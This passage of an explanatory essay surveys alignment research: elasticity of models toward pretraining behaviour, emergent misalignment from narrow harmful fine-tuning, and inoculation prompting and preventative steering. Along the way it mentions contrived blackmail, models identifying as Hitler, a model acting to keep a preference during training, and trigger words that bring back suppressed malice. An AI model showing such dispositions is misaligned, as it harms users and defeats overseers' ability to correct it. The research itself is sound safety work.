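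Google DeepMind's later paper *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* is consistent with the main finding. It reports that most of the safety-related properties its researchers examined came from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers warn against applying this result to other models or to future versions of Gemini. Zhao and colleagues also showed, in their work on mathematical formats, how habits from early data can shape later training.

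Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing examples that show an unwanted trait from supervised fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly as a way to prevent the trait. The paper studied negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. The remaining examples might still teach a trait in a less obvious form, so a trait that survives filtering is not necessarily entrenched.

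### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim about persistence. It argues that models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them.

Their theory treats a model as an ideal compressor of all its training data. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller set of examples of good behaviour, and $D_3$ a still smaller set added later. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$, then

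$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

If the pretraining dataset is a thousand times larger than the set of examples of good behaviour, adding new data harms the fit to those examples a thousand times as fast as it harms the fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. A compressor with limited capacity does best by favouring the larger dataset. But the theorem assumes the model fits all three datasets together and each follows a particular statistical distribution. In practice, models train on them one after another, and the theorem doesn't show what gradient descent does in that case.

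In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during supervised fine-tuning and collected each version's answers. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training on earlier versions' answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For one Llama model, the loss was 0.159 in that direction and 0.202 in the other. In the closest case, the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

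All three versions had already been fine-tuned, so this does not directly test a return to pretraining. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If an earlier version gives more repetitive answers, training on them will produce a lower loss even if the model has no tendency to go back. Comparing each version's loss on its own answers would help separate these explanations.

Another experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended up lower. Results were similar for positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

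A model that is confident in safe answers makes a larger error on unsafe ones, so it gets a larger gradient and its safety falls faster. But if safety were a single adjustable number, the model that started higher could never end up lower, so the reversal needs another explanation. Elasticity is one. Another is that more safe training might have taught the model a clearer distinction between safe and unsafe answers, which later training could then reverse more easily.

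The experiment also trained directly on unsafe answers, so the models were partly learning new behaviour, not just reverting to earlier behaviour. Training on data unrelated to safety would better test whether the earlier behaviour persists. Ji and colleagues measured losses and behaviour, so their results don't show whether pretrained circuits survived or the models learned new ones. They acknowledge not testing elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

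None of these experiments tests self-protection, although researchers have seen a language model act to keep a preference during training.

### Why a general disposition can beat a narrow one

Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a language model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and experts who were surveyed failed to predict it. The model could instead have learned to give bad advice only about medicine, which would have fitted the training data just as well.

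In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why the general disposition wins. They trained models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere by penalizing changes to the models' answers in other areas. So models can learn the narrow disposition, even though ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general one.

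The later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general solution is both more efficient and more stable. According to a Papernotes summary, the paper measures efficiency by the size of the changes to the weights, and stability by how well the solution withstands disturbances to them. The general solution needs smaller changes, much like the more efficient circuit in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking.

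A small illustration shows how efficiency could produce this result. Suppose that bad medical advice requires a total push of 1. A general weight $u$ affects every answer. A narrow weight $v$ works only on medical questions, where its input has size $m$, so the total push on medical questions is $u + mv$. Gradient descent on medical questions alone changes $v$ by $m$ times as much as $u$. Starting from zero, it ends with

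$$u = \frac{1}{1+m^2}, \qquad v = \frac{m}{1+m^2}$$

With $m = 0.5$, the general weight ends at 0.8, so answers on every other topic get 80% of the push towards harm. A purely narrow solution would need $v = 2$, twice the weight of the purely general solution. Even with $m = 1$, when the two are equally efficient, training would split the push evenly and the model would still become partly malicious on other topics. The medical data do not discourage this, because they contain no examples of how to behave on those topics. Soligo and colleagues use a penalty to discourage it.

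A reader of *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* proposed a similar explanation, that a change in personality can apply to every input, whereas conditional behaviour requires the model to learn how inputs and outputs are related. The reader added that some personalities are conditional too, so the distinction isn't sharp.

A small number of added weights can also produce the harmful disposition. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced a simplified version by training small add-ons, called adapters, in just nine layers of a 14-billion-weight model. Each adapter could change its layer's output along only one direction.

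These studies compare the size and stability of weight changes as well as behaviour, but they don't trace a complete circuit. They also examine a built-in advantage for one solution, rather than a growing lead between equally efficient ones. Another reader asked whether a path of low loss connects the narrow and general solutions. If so, ordinary training might gradually turn a narrow disposition into a general one, but a region of high loss between them could make the narrow one last.

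### Requesting a trait so that training doesn't instil it

Whether a model learns a general or a conditional solution also matters for inoculation prompting, which means requesting an unwanted trait in the training prompts. Developers might add "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example of insecure code, then omit the instruction at deployment. If this works through gradient starvation, the prompt already elicits the trait during training, which leaves little gradient for the model to learn to show it without the prompt.

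Inoculation often works when the prompt is absent at test time. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code with that instruction did not show emergent misalignment by default. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models that could come to identify as Hitler after fine-tuning. One inoculation prompt eliminated this behaviour when no prompt was given at test time. With a different inoculation prompt, 6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 11% without inoculation.

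But the models had still learned the traits to some degree. The insecure-code models became malicious again when told "You are evil", and even instructions to write insecure or secure code brought back some of the behaviour. In the Hitler experiment, restoring the inoculation prompt that had worked perfectly made the models identify as him 90% of the time, and slight paraphrases of it also had a strong effect. Some seemingly harmless prompts, including a request to act as a helpful, honest and harmless language model, increased other misaligned answers.

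*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness when it used an invented word to mark a quarantined environment. Several related words in the prompt raised the measured rate of misalignment:

| Word in the test prompt | Misalignment on familiar kinds of test | Misalignment on new kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
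| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |

These words had no such effect without the fine-tuning, so the models must have learned to associate misbehaviour with them. The association was crude, since a prompt that negated the inoculation instruction often still triggered the misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared models' internal activity before they began to answer. Prompts that produced activity more like the inoculation prompt's tended to bring back more of the suppressed behaviour. The comparison doesn't identify the circuit responsible.

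So inoculation may work in part by making the trait conditional on the prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes it this way and tests a further round of training that teaches the model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is added back.

The earlier illustration can separate this from starvation. Suppose the prompt supplies a share $b$ of the required push before training begins. A general weight $u$ and a prompt-dependent weight $v$ learn the rest, and $m$ is now the size of the prompt's signal to $v$. After training, the trait's strength without the prompt is

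$$u = \frac{1-b}{1+m^2}$$

| | Push from the prompt before training ($b$) | Signal for the conditional weight ($m$) | Trait without the prompt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly starvation | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Only a conditional trait | 0 | 3 | 0.1 |

The two inoculated models would behave the same without the prompt, and both would show the full trait with it. Researchers can distinguish them only by measuring how strongly the prompt elicits the trait before training.

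The evidence that starvation explains inoculation is mixed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts which elicit a trait more strongly also tend to inoculate against it better, as starvation predicts. But in the paper's own experiments on emergent misalignment, inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the trait before training, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. Starvation could do little in those cases. It is a plausible partial cause of inoculation, but the experiments haven't established how much it contributes.

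Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues described in *Persona Vectors* (2025), applies the same idea to a model's internal activity. They identified a direction associated with a trait, such as malice, by comparing a model's activity when it did and did not display the trait. During fine-tuning, they added a vector in that direction, so the weights had to change less to move the activity that way. When they removed the vector after training, the trait was weaker than after ordinary fine-tuning. The model's general abilities also suffered less than when they subtracted the vector from a finished model's activity.

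Experimenters have more control over $b$ with an added vector than with a prompt, because they can choose the vector's exact size. But a lower rate of the trait after the vector is removed wouldn't prove starvation, since the weights could learn to produce the trait only when the vector is present. Researchers would need to measure the gradient reaching the trait's weights with and without the vector, then restore the vector after training to check for a conditional trait. Starvation also wouldn't protect the model permanently, because if developers later trained on the same data without the vector, the error would return and the trait could grow.
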